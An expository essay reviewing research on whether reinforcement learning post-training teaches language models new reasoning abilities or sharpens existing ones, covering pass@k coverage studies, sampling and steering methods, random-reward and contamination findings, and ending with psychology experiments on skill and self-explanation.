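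In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) offer an explanation based on a task in which a program can check every step. They trained a small transformer from scratch on rules for rewriting strings. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single target letter. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for ending on the right letter in the right format, even if some steps broke the rules.

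The model had 256 tokens for each attempt, and some problems would have taken more if it had applied the rules it had learned one at a time. To finish these, it had to combine rules. For example, it could rewrite "bae" directly as "a" instead of first rewriting it as "bc".

On the two hardest sets, with 16 problems each, the original model solved none in 1,024 tries per problem. After reinforcement learning, it solved some problems of this difficulty within 16 tries. Valid combined steps became common only gradually, overtaking single-rule steps after about 12,500 rounds of training. Training the model to imitate successful attempts worked faster at first but then stalled, and left many more invalid shortcuts.

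The difference comes from the failed attempts, which imitation discards. In the earlier example of eight attempts with two successes, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in one success and five failures. Its total is 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, so reinforcement learning makes the shortcut less likely. Imitation trains the model to reproduce the whole successful attempt, including the shortcut. A valid shortcut that appears in both successes and one failure has a total of about +2.9, so reinforcement learning makes it more likely.

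Training on final answers can improve the reasoning steps without anyone checking them, as long as bad steps are more common in attempts that reach wrong answers than in those that reach right ones.

The 256-token limit complicates the comparison with the original model. The unsolved problems used the same rules as the easy ones and were only longer, so the original model might have solved them one rule at a time if it had been allowed more tokens. Reinforcement learning clearly added a shorter method. That is a real gain under the limit, but a weaker result than solving a problem the original model could not have solved at any length.

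Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, which had to simplify logical circuits within a token limit. They first taught it to remove one gate at a time. It then solved 39 of the 40 problems that fit within the limit, but rarely any of the longer ones, even in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 tries each. It also simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, which is valid because "Y xor Y" is always false. It had neither seen nor needed this step in training, yet applied it correctly in 7 of 9 test circuits, so it had learned more than a list of rewarded strings.

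### Problems just beyond the model's reach

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from, so the difficulty of the training problems should matter. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this by training a model of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems, such as ones about animals in a zoo, that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They then used reinforcement learning to train copies of the model on problems from different ranges of difficulty. To exclude lucky guesses, they counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

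On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on a single try but did not change the share of problems solved within 128 tries. The base model could already solve nearly all of these given enough tries. On longer problems, the share solved within 128 tries rose by up to 42%, but only with suitable training problems. Training worked best on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which were just beyond what the model had seen in pretraining but which it still occasionally solved. This training also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems of 17 to 20 operations was much less effective.

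Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles their results with those of Yue and colleagues. Standard mathematics and programming benchmarks resemble much of the text in pretraining data, so they may be like the problems of 2 to 10 operations, where further training adds little beyond reliability. This is plausible, but nobody can measure how well pretraining covered a real benchmark as exactly as Zhang and colleagues could in their own data.

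They also found that a small amount of earlier exposure mattered a lot. They used two settings for the word problems, one of which appeared in pretraining only in the simplest problems, those with two operations, if at all. When these problems made up none of the pretraining data, or 0.1% of it, reinforcement learning on a mixture of both settings did not teach the model to solve long problems in the rare setting. When they made up 1%, it did, even for problems with 20 operations.

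Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, using facts about invented people. In one question, the model must give the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's chief editor. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to remember the partner and the partner's occupation from training. It therefore needs two skills, recalling facts and using facts from the prompt.

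A model trained to imitate written steps on about 181,000 such questions was 90% accurate on new people when the chain of relationships was familiar. Its accuracy fell to 76% on new chains of familiar relationships, and to 18% when a chain contained a relationship that no training question had used. A second model, trained on the two skills separately, scored 35%, 28% and 24% on the same tests. Reinforcement learning on the combined questions then improved the second model a great deal and the first almost not at all, leaving the second well ahead on unfamiliar relationships.

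Correct written steps were therefore not enough to produce a general method. In the parity proofs, written steps help the learner find one fixed function, and the test uses the same function. The biography test also requires the model to follow relationships it never practiced following.

### When knowing the parts is not enough

None of these experiments shows that practicing skills one at a time teaches a model to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested whether it does, using common data structures. In one task, the model starts with the list [1, 2, 3], inserts 4 at position 2, deletes the item at position 0 and then inserts 5 at position 1. Counting from zero, the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3].

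A copy of Qwen3-4B trained on single operations got better at them but improved little or not at all on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. A second copy, trained on sequences for the same number of steps, improved on sequences and was about as good as the first on single operations. Two other models showed the same pattern.

Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each operation wrong 2% of the time, independently, it will make at least one error in about 33% of sequences of 20. But He and colleagues prove that the problem can be worse than this, because sequences also lead to situations that single operations rarely involve. Their bound on the chance of failure is

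chance of failing the sequence ≤ C × error rate on single operations

where C measures how well practice on single operations covers the situations that arise in sequences. C is at least the number of operations whenever the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake. With 20 operations and perfect coverage, the bound is 20 × 2% = 40%. If some situations are ten times rarer in practice than they should be, C can be 200, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. A task that branches and then combines the results creates situations that single-operation practice never includes, so even a perfect score on single operations guarantees nothing about the whole.

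*OMEGA* (2025) found a similar gap in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on individual skills, models often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that required combining two.

These findings fit those of Yuan and colleagues, whose model also failed to combine functions after practicing them one at a time. Together, the results suggest that a model needs some grasp of the parts and practice on problems that require several at once. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which builds on the string functions, training on combinations sometimes generalized better than training on separate parts. The paper recommends using imitation to cover all the parts and reinforcement learning for new combinations.

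In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tried to predict from a model's starting point whether reinforcement learning would work. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and the model earned a reward only if every step was correct.

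| Training before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B: before and after | Gemma-3-1B: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| F only, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.3%, 17.2% | 0.1%, 23.4% |
| F and G separately | 0%, 0% | 0%, 47.6% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 6.4%, 45.2% | 54.8%, 97.9% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 75.1%, 98.8% | 96.0%, 98.9% |

The numbers are accuracies on a single try. Qwen3-1.7B could perform F and G perfectly, but it never got a sequence right, and reinforcement learning left it at zero. A hundred examples of sequences were enough to change that. Gemma seemed to start from the same position but rose to 47.6%. Qu checked the training logs and found that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. Those rare successes probably gave training something to reinforce.

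The models trained on F and then on 300 sequences still scored close to zero when asked to perform G alone, yet they used G correctly in some sequences and improved with reinforcement learning. This weakens the claim that a model must first master each part separately. Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show whether measuring the parts predicts anything that occasional complete successes don't already predict.

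On the problems used for training, rewarding the model's occasional successes largely just selects what it can already do, but the gains extended to harder problems. Yuan and colleagues rewarded solutions to two-function problems, which the model could already solve given many tries, and it improved on five-function problems, which it had rarely solved even with many tries. Similarly, training on problems with 11–14 operations improved Zhang and colleagues' model on problems with 15–20. Selecting among existing solutions at one level of difficulty can therefore produce solutions at a higher level that the model almost never produced before.

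### Whether a new combination is a new ability

Even if the models only rearranged operations they already had, the result can count as a new ability, because a definition that excluded rearrangement would also exclude most of what people learn. A child who can add and multiply single digits, but doesn't know how to combine these steps into long multiplication, can't work out 347 × 86 on paper. We would normally say that learning the procedure gives her a new ability, although she already knew every step. Yuan and colleagues make the same comparison, citing the psychologist John Anderson's account of how people build skills from simpler ones.

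Li and Liu's standard of practical reach leads to the same conclusion without the analogy, although that conclusion still depends on the number of tries. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 tries has only about a 1% chance of succeeding in 1,024, so it will usually appear unable to solve the problem.

A better objection applies to the string experiments in particular. Before Llama was taught the functions, it had already been trained on huge amounts of text, probably including a lot of code with one function inside another. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning may have amplified an existing habit of combining functions. If so, the model learned when to use an ability it already had. The sorted failures fit this explanation, since the model's most common mistake was to ignore the combination, and so does the improvement on Countdown.

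The rewriting experiment is less open to this objection, because the researchers generated all the pretraining data and none of it contained combined steps. Pretraining still had to supply more than the individual rules. Models that had rarely seen several reductions in a row didn't reliably develop shortcuts, even when their data contained as many reductions in total as the data of models that did. Reinforcement learning seems to have built new steps out of sequences the model had already begun to follow.

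I would therefore count the best of these results as new ability in the ordinary sense, at least for small models and artificial tasks.

 

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions, and later that month its model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, describes how specialists spent weeks trying to understand the proof of the conjecture, including his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it since about 2009. Systems trained to reason can therefore solve problems that no person had solved, so they aren't just repeating solutions from their training data. But this doesn't show how much the reasoning training contributed, because these systems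 also depend on their pretraining, their size and the amount of computation they use on each problem. The published proofs are also a selection. In August, Noam Brown of OpenAI said of an earlier set that the company had tried other major problems without success (quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, recalls that GPT 5.5 made little progress on a problem that OpenAI's newer system solved about a month later, but the two may differ in many ways besides their reasoning training. To credit that training, researchers would have to give the same system's base model the same problems and a comparable amount of computation, and use a proof checker to pick out any successes.

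## The case that training selects abilities the model already has

In 2025, Yue and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on smaller models that anyone can download, measuring the coverage of each base model and its trained version on the same problems. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained version should still be ahead after hundreds of tries, but it was usually behind.

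This is the main evidence for the view that reinforcement learning selects among solutions the base model already writes. The trained model is more reliable but solves few problems the base model couldn't.

### What happens with more tries

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions that other researchers had trained on school and competition problems, rewarding only correct answers. The base models were Qwen2.5, in sizes from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on six sets of problems, from school word problems to AIME, allowing up to 128 tries per problem on some sets and up to 1,024 on others.

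With one try per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. But the base models' scores rose faster with more tries and overtook the trained models' scores after tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 tries. Even a trained model that started nearly 30 points ahead on AIME eventually fell behind. The same happened with programming problems and with mathematics problems that include pictures.

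Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and watched both ends of the curve as training went on.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
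| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Over the first 150 training steps, accuracy on new problems more than doubled and coverage hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy on new problems rose by only 3 points and coverage fell by more than 4. Five other training algorithms gave similar results. Making the trained model's output as varied as the base model's did not close the gap in coverage either.

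The trained models also solved mostly the same problems as the base models. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of them among the 23. Since the number of tries was finite, the trained model may have solved that one problem by chance, or the base model may have missed it by chance.

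Imitating a stronger model did widen the range of problems a model could solve. DeepSeek trained a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reproduce traces written by the much larger R1, and this copy solved considerably more problems than its base model at every number of tries. So the test can detect a wider range when there is one, and the selection view is a claim about reinforcement learning specifically.

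### Why coverage falls

If training only selected among existing solutions, coverage should stay level. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, investigated why it falls instead. A model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that helps with one problem also changes its answers to others. They trained models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tracked how updates changed the probability of correct solutions that the base model had written for other problems. That probability tended to fall, and it fell further as training went on. After about 300 steps, average coverage on four test sets had dropped below the base model's.

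Problems the model rarely solves fare worst. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no success about 92% of the time. The model learns nothing from such a group, while updates from easier problems continue to change its weights. A problem it solves half the time, for example, almost always contributes to the update.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small model only on problems it seldom solved, while keeping it close to its earlier behavior, and its coverage rose. The narrowing therefore seems to come from how researchers usually choose problems and updates, so it is weak evidence for any general limit on reinforcement learning.

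### Getting the gain without the training

If the ability is already in the base model, we should be able to bring it out without changing the weights. Reinforcement learning may simply make the base model's most probable responses more probable, which researchers call sharpening. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sharpened a base model directly by raising the probability of each whole response to the fourth power, then rescaling so that the probabilities again added up to 1.

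Suppose a model has three possible responses to a problem. One starts with "Let" and has a probability of 40%, and two start with "So" and have 30% each. Sharpening this distribution by raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling gives the first response 61% and the others 19% each. Lowering the model's "temperature", the usual way to make it less random, sharpens one token at a time and can have the opposite effect. "So" begins 60% of responses and "Let" 40%, so sharpening the first token by the same power reduces "Let" to 16%. Sharpening whole responses favors an opening that leads to one good continuation over an opening that leads to several mediocre ones.

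Karan and Du use an approximation because listing every possible response is impossible. The model writes a draft, then the program picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. The new version usually replaces the old one if the model assigns it a higher probability. The procedure never checks whether the answer is correct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% that reinforcement learning achieved. It did better than the trained model on programming (57.3% against 53.7%) and kept the base model's coverage, but it generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

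This result is less striking than it looks, because lowering the base model's temperature, which makes its word choices less random, had already brought it to 69.0% on MATH-500. That change alone closed about two-thirds of the gap between the base and trained models.

An even smaller intervention is to write the first word or two of the model's response. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, started every response from Olmo-3-7B with a period, two line breaks and "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. Starting Qwen3-14B's responses with "Alright," raised its accuracy on the same test from 72% to 87%. Reinforcement learning also made these openings more likely, raising the probability of Olmo's from 0.14 to 0.65. Longer answers don't explain the gain,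 since some other openings produced responses twice as long but left accuracy below the unaided model's.

"Okay" has this effect because of Olmo's pretraining data. The last part of pretraining included reasoning traces written by other models, and 83% of those traces began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and repeated this part of the training. Starting a response with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy, up from 2.4% with the original data, when the model tended to invent a problem about chicken nuggets.

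This supports the selection view, but the ability that reinforcement learning selected may well have come from earlier training on explicit reasoning. Olmo is a base model only in the sense that it had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. It had already been trained to imitate many written reasoning traces. The researchers found no effective opening for Llama 3.1 8B, and suggest that differences in the reasoning data each model saw could be the reason.

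### Letting the trained model choose the moment

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, worked with a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. Adding a suitable fixed list, called a steering vector, to the activations pushes the model toward some behavior.

The researchers sorted about 430,000 sentences from trained models' traces into kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a vector that made the base model write similar sentences. The base model then worked on problems while the trained model processed the same text. When the trained model's activations indicated that a certain kind of step should come next, a program added the vector for that kind to the base model's activations.

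The best result came from Qwen2.5-32B guided by QwQ-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, the base model scored 63.4%, the guided model 84.4% and QwQ 86.4%. Guidance recovered 91% of the 23-point gap while steering about 12% of the tokens. When the guide had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, guidance recovered 3.5% to 58% of the gap between base model and guide on MATH-500. This difference fits what Yue and colleagues found about imitation.

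The title still claims more than the experiment supports. Besides the vectors for particular steps, the program used a general vector that made the output resemble a trained model's writing overall. With this vector alone, the base model reached 76.8%, closing 58% of the gap. Adding the step vectors at randomly chosen moments raised this to 77.8%, so choosing the right kind of step at the right time accounted for about 7 of the 21 points. The trained model also had some influence on what was written, not just on when each step occurred, because the program tried several strengths for each vector and kept the next token to which the trained model gave the highest probability.

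### A few tokens the base model would not choose

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested several of these explanations against each other on harder problems. Reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.00% to 19.32% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with one try each. For each way of helping the base model, they calculated

recovery = (accuracy with help − base accuracy) / (trained accuracy − base accuracy)

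Their most successful method compares the two models' most probable next tokens, given the text so far. If these match, the base model samples the next token as usual; otherwise, the method uses the trained model's token. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens this way, and accuracy was 18.44%, a recovery of 8.44 / 9.32, or about 90.5%.

| Help given to the base model | Accuracy, 1 try | Share of the gain |
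|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00% | 0% |
| Sharpening, at positions where the models probably differ | 9.84% | none |
| First word "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| The trained model's top token at disagreements | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| (The trained model itself) | 19.32% | 100% |

Karan and Du's full method did no better. On the 2022–2024 problems it left accuracy at 10.00%. On the 2025 problems it helped, but no more than always choosing the most probable token. It also made the model more likely to repeat itself or never finish, and the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. On MATH-500, sharpening recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain for three different models, far less than Karan and Du's results imply. One reason is that Zhang and colleagues measured from a base model already running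 at a fairly low temperature, so they didn't count the easy part of the improvement.

The mixed responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so replacing four percent of them means roughly 250 replacements in each response. Each replacement can affect what follows, because the model reads it before writing the next token. Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or by 5, and the base model has just written "50 + 20 = 70". If the next word is "So", the response will probably end with the wrong answer, 70, but after "Wait", the most natural continuation is to ask whether some numbers have been counted twice. The 10 multiples of 10 have been, so the answer is 60. The base model can do that subtraction once a word like "Wait" leads it to check. Zhang and colleagues show a trained model doing much the same on a real AIME problem, where the base model had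 missed the overlap between two families of solutions.

The improvement does not come mainly from words such as "Wait". In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 tries, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and fewer than 3% involved words such as "Alright" and "Wait". A simple rule that inserted "Wait" whenever the base model started a new heading after a formula cut accuracy to 4.48%, because misplaced pauses interrupted reasoning that was going well.

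Both sides of the debate can cite this experiment. The base model wrote 96% of the tokens, including most of the calculation, and could continue sensibly from those the trained model supplied, so training didn't need to teach it algebra. But the trained model supplied the other 4% where the base model's top choice was a different token. Using the base model's choice there instead made accuracy nearly 4 points lower, so the trained model's choices mattered.

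The base model can still write a token it would not choose, because it gives that token some probability and will sometimes sample it. But when a solution needs several such tokens, their probabilities multiply. If ten of the 250 replacements were essential and the base model made each one 80% of the time, it would make all ten in about 11% of attempts. If it made each one 30% of the time, it would make all ten in about 6 attempts per million. The same small set of changes can therefore make the model more reliable on one problem and, on another, let it reach a solution that the base model would be unlikely to find in any practical number of attempts.

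The results for 256 tries support the same conclusion. The base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so training would appear to have added nothing by the comparison Yue and colleagues used. The mixture of the two solved 67.5%. Choosing at random between complete responses from the two models, in proportions that gave the same accuracy on one try, solved only 61.5%. The mixture's lead over the trained model is statistically reliable, but its lead over the base model could be chance. Still, the trained model had evidently learned useful choices that its own coverage didn't reveal, perhaps because training had also made its responses so alike. Sixteen responses to a problem began in about 16 different ways for the base model and 3 for the trained one.

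None of this shows that the base model could have succeeded alone. The mixed system runs the trained model at every step to decide where to intervene. A chess master might win a beginner's game by overruling one move in 25, but that wouldn't show that the beginner already knew how to win.

### Random rewards and a single training problem

One surprising piece of evidence for selection is that a model can improve at math even when its training rewards are random. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from something already in the model or from the mechanics of training.

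The effect did not generalize well. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations.

One explanation involves the proportional limit on how far a single update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, but a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Random increases and decreases may then fail to cancel out, and favor whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing something like computer code, which works well for it. Critics calculate that this bias is too small to matter. They argue that the gains depend on the strength of the starting model, since they also found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

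The remaining explanation is that the model had been trained on the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark free of this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving memorized answers.

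Presentation may also account for part of the improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen-Math models are very sensitive to prompt format, and that some experiments left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. An unsuitable prompt artificially lowers a base model's starting score, so almost any training that gets the model to use a consistent format will look like progress. This effect can be large. In Zhang and colleagues' own training run, which used correct rewards, the share of attempts with no valid final answer fell from 41% to less than 3%.

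*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested random and correct rewards on models saved at different stages of pretraining. Early models barely improved with any rewards. Later ones improved only with correct rewards, and some saved later still also reached high accuracy with random ones. The selection view roughly predicts this pattern, since a model has to acquire an ability before later training can bring it out. The pattern also means that success with random rewards on one model is little evidence of what correct rewards do for another.

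Venhoff and colleagues cite another group's experiment, in which reinforcement learning on one carefully chosen problem markedly improved a model's reasoning. Since a model can't learn much mathematics from one problem, most of the skill must have been there beforehand. The model can still learn from it to write out its steps, check them and finish with an answer, which an opening "Okay" also prompts it to do.

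Contamination also weakens some of the evidence for selection. Karan and Du's best-known result uses Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, and that base model seems to have memorized many of the benchmark's problems. Memorization would make it appear to already have the ability to solve them. This objection applies less to the crossing curves, because Yue and colleagues also saw them in Llama.

### Are the extra successes only guesses?

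Critics of pass@k argue that base models catch up through lucky guesses, and that the trained model is more capable because it reaches its answers by sound reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposed counting an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. A smaller language model judged the steps of each solution that had a correct answer several times. Under this measure, called CoT-Pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B lost many of its successes, while its trained version kept its high scores even when every judgment had to be favorable. The researchers also read many solutions themselves and found that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning.

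The judges in this procedure are unreliable. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested them by inserting errors into either the steps or the final answer of solutions. The judges mainly responded to whether the steps and the answer agreed. They did not reliably detect errors in the steps, and they passed most of the wrong answers. The measure did separate base from trained models for the older Qwen2.5 model, but on newer models it gave almost the same results as ordinary pass@k. Its results are therefore weak evidence against base models, though the flawed solutions that people found by reading still count as evidence.

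Hand checks by other researchers suggest that base models can reach correct answers through valid reasoning, not just by guessing. Yue and colleagues looked at the school problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, where guessing should matter most. The base model had written at least one correct derivation for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. Among the hardest of these, they found sound reasoning from the base model on 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case, and from the trained model on 4 of 6. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports valid reasoning for most correct answers in a random sample.

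These findings conflict less than they seem. A base model can reach the right answer nine times by bad reasoning and once by good reasoning. Grading each solution would show mostly poor reasoning, but coverage requires only one good solution. Programming is a cleaner test because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess, and the curves cross there too. Guessing inflates base models' coverage in mathematics, by an amount nobody has measured well, but it doesn't account for the crossing.

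### An ability that shows once in a thousand tries

If a base model produces a sound solution once in a thousand tries, whether it "has" the ability depends partly on what produced that success.

Two models can both solve an AIME problem about once in 1,000 attempts for different reasons. The first guesses a number from 0 to 999. The second has to make ten correct decisions and gets each one right half the time, so it gets all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts. Their pass@k scores are almost identical for every k. But if someone supplies the first five decisions, the second model's chance rises to 1 in 32, while the first model is still guessing. The second model has most of the abilities it needs but can't reliably combine them. The base models above are more like the second model, because they did much better when 4% of their tokens were replaced or when they were given a good first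 word.

A good answer that follows when the response starts with "Okay" is better evidence of existing ability than one success among 1,000 tries, because a user can add the word every time and needs neither repeated attempts nor a way to recognize the right answer. Wang and colleagues distinguish what a model can do from what it is likely to do. An ability that two tokens bring out easily counts as something the model can do, but one that appears only when a better model chooses 250 tokens hardly does.

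It also matters whether anyone can identify the correct answer among the model's attempts. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can get a proof from the base model, using a thousand times as many attempts. A patient asking about a drug interaction has no such checker and can't tell the right answer from the 999 wrong ones. Choosing the most common answer doesn't help either, since the right answer is rare. Yue and colleagues accept that success within an astronomical number of attempts would mean nothing, but reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024, which is a practical number. That reply is reasonable for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

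But being able to do something normally includes being able to do it when asked, so a student who solves half of a set of problems has more ability than one who solves one in a thousand. By that standard, a model that goes from 0.1% to 50% on a single try has gained a good deal of competence, even if every step it takes appeared somewhere in the base model's output. The selection view is right that much of this gain can be had by easier means, at least on problems like those in MATH-500. On AIME, however, sharpening recovered none of the gain and one word recovered about a third. Most of it came from the trained model's better choices in the middle of the work. In the experiments with string functions, the trained model's lead grew with more tries, which shows that such choices can sometimes add up to solutions the base model almost never finds.

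## How skill and explanation come apart in people

If the reasoning trace is a separate layer, a model could learn to explain a task well without getting better at it, or get better for reasons that its explanations leave out. Psychologists have found examples of both in people.

### Learning to run a sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people learn to control simulated systems on a computer and then answer written questions about them. In one system, the learner runs a sugar factory and tries to keep its output at 9,000 tons by choosing how many workers to employ. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the rule, which the learner never sees:

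new output = 2 × workers − previous output

The program measures output in thousands of tons and workers in hundreds, and keeps both numbers between 1 and 12. On about two-thirds of turns, it also raises or lowers the output by one.

The rule is hard to guess because a constant workforce doesn't produce a constant output. Suppose output is 6,000 tons and the learner hires 800 workers. Ignoring the random part, the next output is 2 × 8 − 6 = 10, or 10,000 tons. If she keeps 800 workers, output falls to 2 × 8 − 10 = 6, or 6,000 tons, and keeps alternating between the two. A workforce of 900 holds output at 9,000 tons only if it is already at that level.

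Practice made people significantly better at controlling the systems but no better at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Talking aloud during the task had no effect on either on its own, but it improved control when combined with verbal instruction.

Instruction improved people's answers, so the questions could detect learning. Testing practice alone would have left open the possibility that the questions were too hard to show what people had learned. The last result suggests that the instruction contained something useful for control, but that people didn't apply it until they had to talk through the task.

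Berry and Broadbent also found that better controllers tended to answer fewer questions correctly. Nine of the ten correlations were negative, though only one was statistically significant on its own. Some psychologists took this as evidence of two competing kinds of learning, but Buchner and colleagues (including Berry) proposed a simpler explanation. A good controller spends most turns near the target and so sees little of how the factory behaves away from it, but the questions cover the factory's whole range.

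They tested this on 38 students, who each had two runs of 30 turns. In the second run, students who saw more of the factory's possible changes hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). A second experiment, with 81 students, supported the explanation less well. Students whose target changed between runs saw more of the factory's possible changes than students with a fixed target, but they answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 out of 24, compared with 9.7).

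This explanation covers the correlations but not the effects of instruction, which Buchner and colleagues set aside. Still, there are other reasons to doubt that skill and explanation generally separate. Buchner and colleagues expected anyone who practiced long enough to work out the equation and then do well on both measures. In two later experiments, Berry and Broadbent found that the relationship between skill and reportable knowledge depends on how obvious the link is between a decision and its effect. The type of question also matters. In *Conscious knowledge and changes in performance in sequence learning*, Perruchet and Amorim (1992) gave recall and recognition tests to people who had practiced responding to a repeating sequence, and found that they had reliable conscious knowledge of parts of it.

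### Giving reasons for a choice

People's explanations of their own choices can be wrong even when they sound natural. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked 52 passersby which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

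In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Studying the relevant pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by using a theory about what would plausibly cause them, not by observing their own thinking. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without certain descriptive passages. Removing the passages made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact. Students who had read the passages said they increased the impact, and students who had not read them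 predicted almost exactly the same effect, so reading the passages gave students no better insight into their influence.

We can't infer from these experiments how often people's explanations are wrong in general. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations largely because they expected people to be mistaken, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also expected explanations to be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Most of their evidence concerns groups, so it doesn't show which individuals were wrong. If word pairs raise the share of people who answer "Tide" from 10% to 20%, about half of those who say it would have said it anyway, and for them "my mother uses it" may be the true reason.

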